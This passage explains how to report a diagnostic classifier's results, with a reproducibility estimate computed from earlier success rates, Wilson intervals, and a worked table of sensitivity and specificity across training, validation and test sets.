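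Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of papers whose findings others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They applied success rates from an earlier study rather than trying to reproduce papers themselves. In that study, researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared code and data (86%) and 5 of 15 that shared only data (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and 27% used public data without sharing code, so the estimate is 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64. The Wilson interval for 6 out of 7 is 0.49 to 0.97, so the true figure could be well below 64%.

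### A filled-in example

A short report can meet the main requirements that all these guidelines set for a classifier's results. The example below uses the 1,000 test patients from earlier sections, with invented results for the training and validation sets. Disease is the positive class.

| Data set | Diseased | Healthy | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
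| Training | 300 | 2,700 | 285 | 15 | 108 | 2,592 | 0.950 | 0.960 |
| Validation | 100 | 900 | 85 | 15 | 86 | 814 | 0.850 | 0.904 |
| Test | 100 | 900 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

The accompanying text could read:

> We divided 5,000 patients at random into training, validation and test sets, keeping the share with the disease at 10% in each. No patient was in more than one set. We trained the classifier with 20 different settings and kept the one with the highest AUC on the validation set. We then set the threshold at 0.31, the highest value that gave a sensitivity of at least 0.85 on the validation set. Our primary metric, which we chose before running the test, was sensitivity on the test set. We scored the test set once. Sensitivity was 0.80 (95% Wilson interval 0.71 to 0.87), specificity was 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) and precision was 0.47 (0.40 to 0.55).

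The separate rows show that the classifier fits its training patients much better than new ones. It reached the target sensitivity of 0.85 on the validation set but fell short on the test set. The test-set interval includes 0.85, so chance could explain the shortfall. The text gives intervals only for the test results because the training and validation results are biased upwards.

The same format works for cross-validation, with one row per fold and a final row for the pooled counts. If some patients contributed several scans, the authors should also state whether the counts are of scans or patients.
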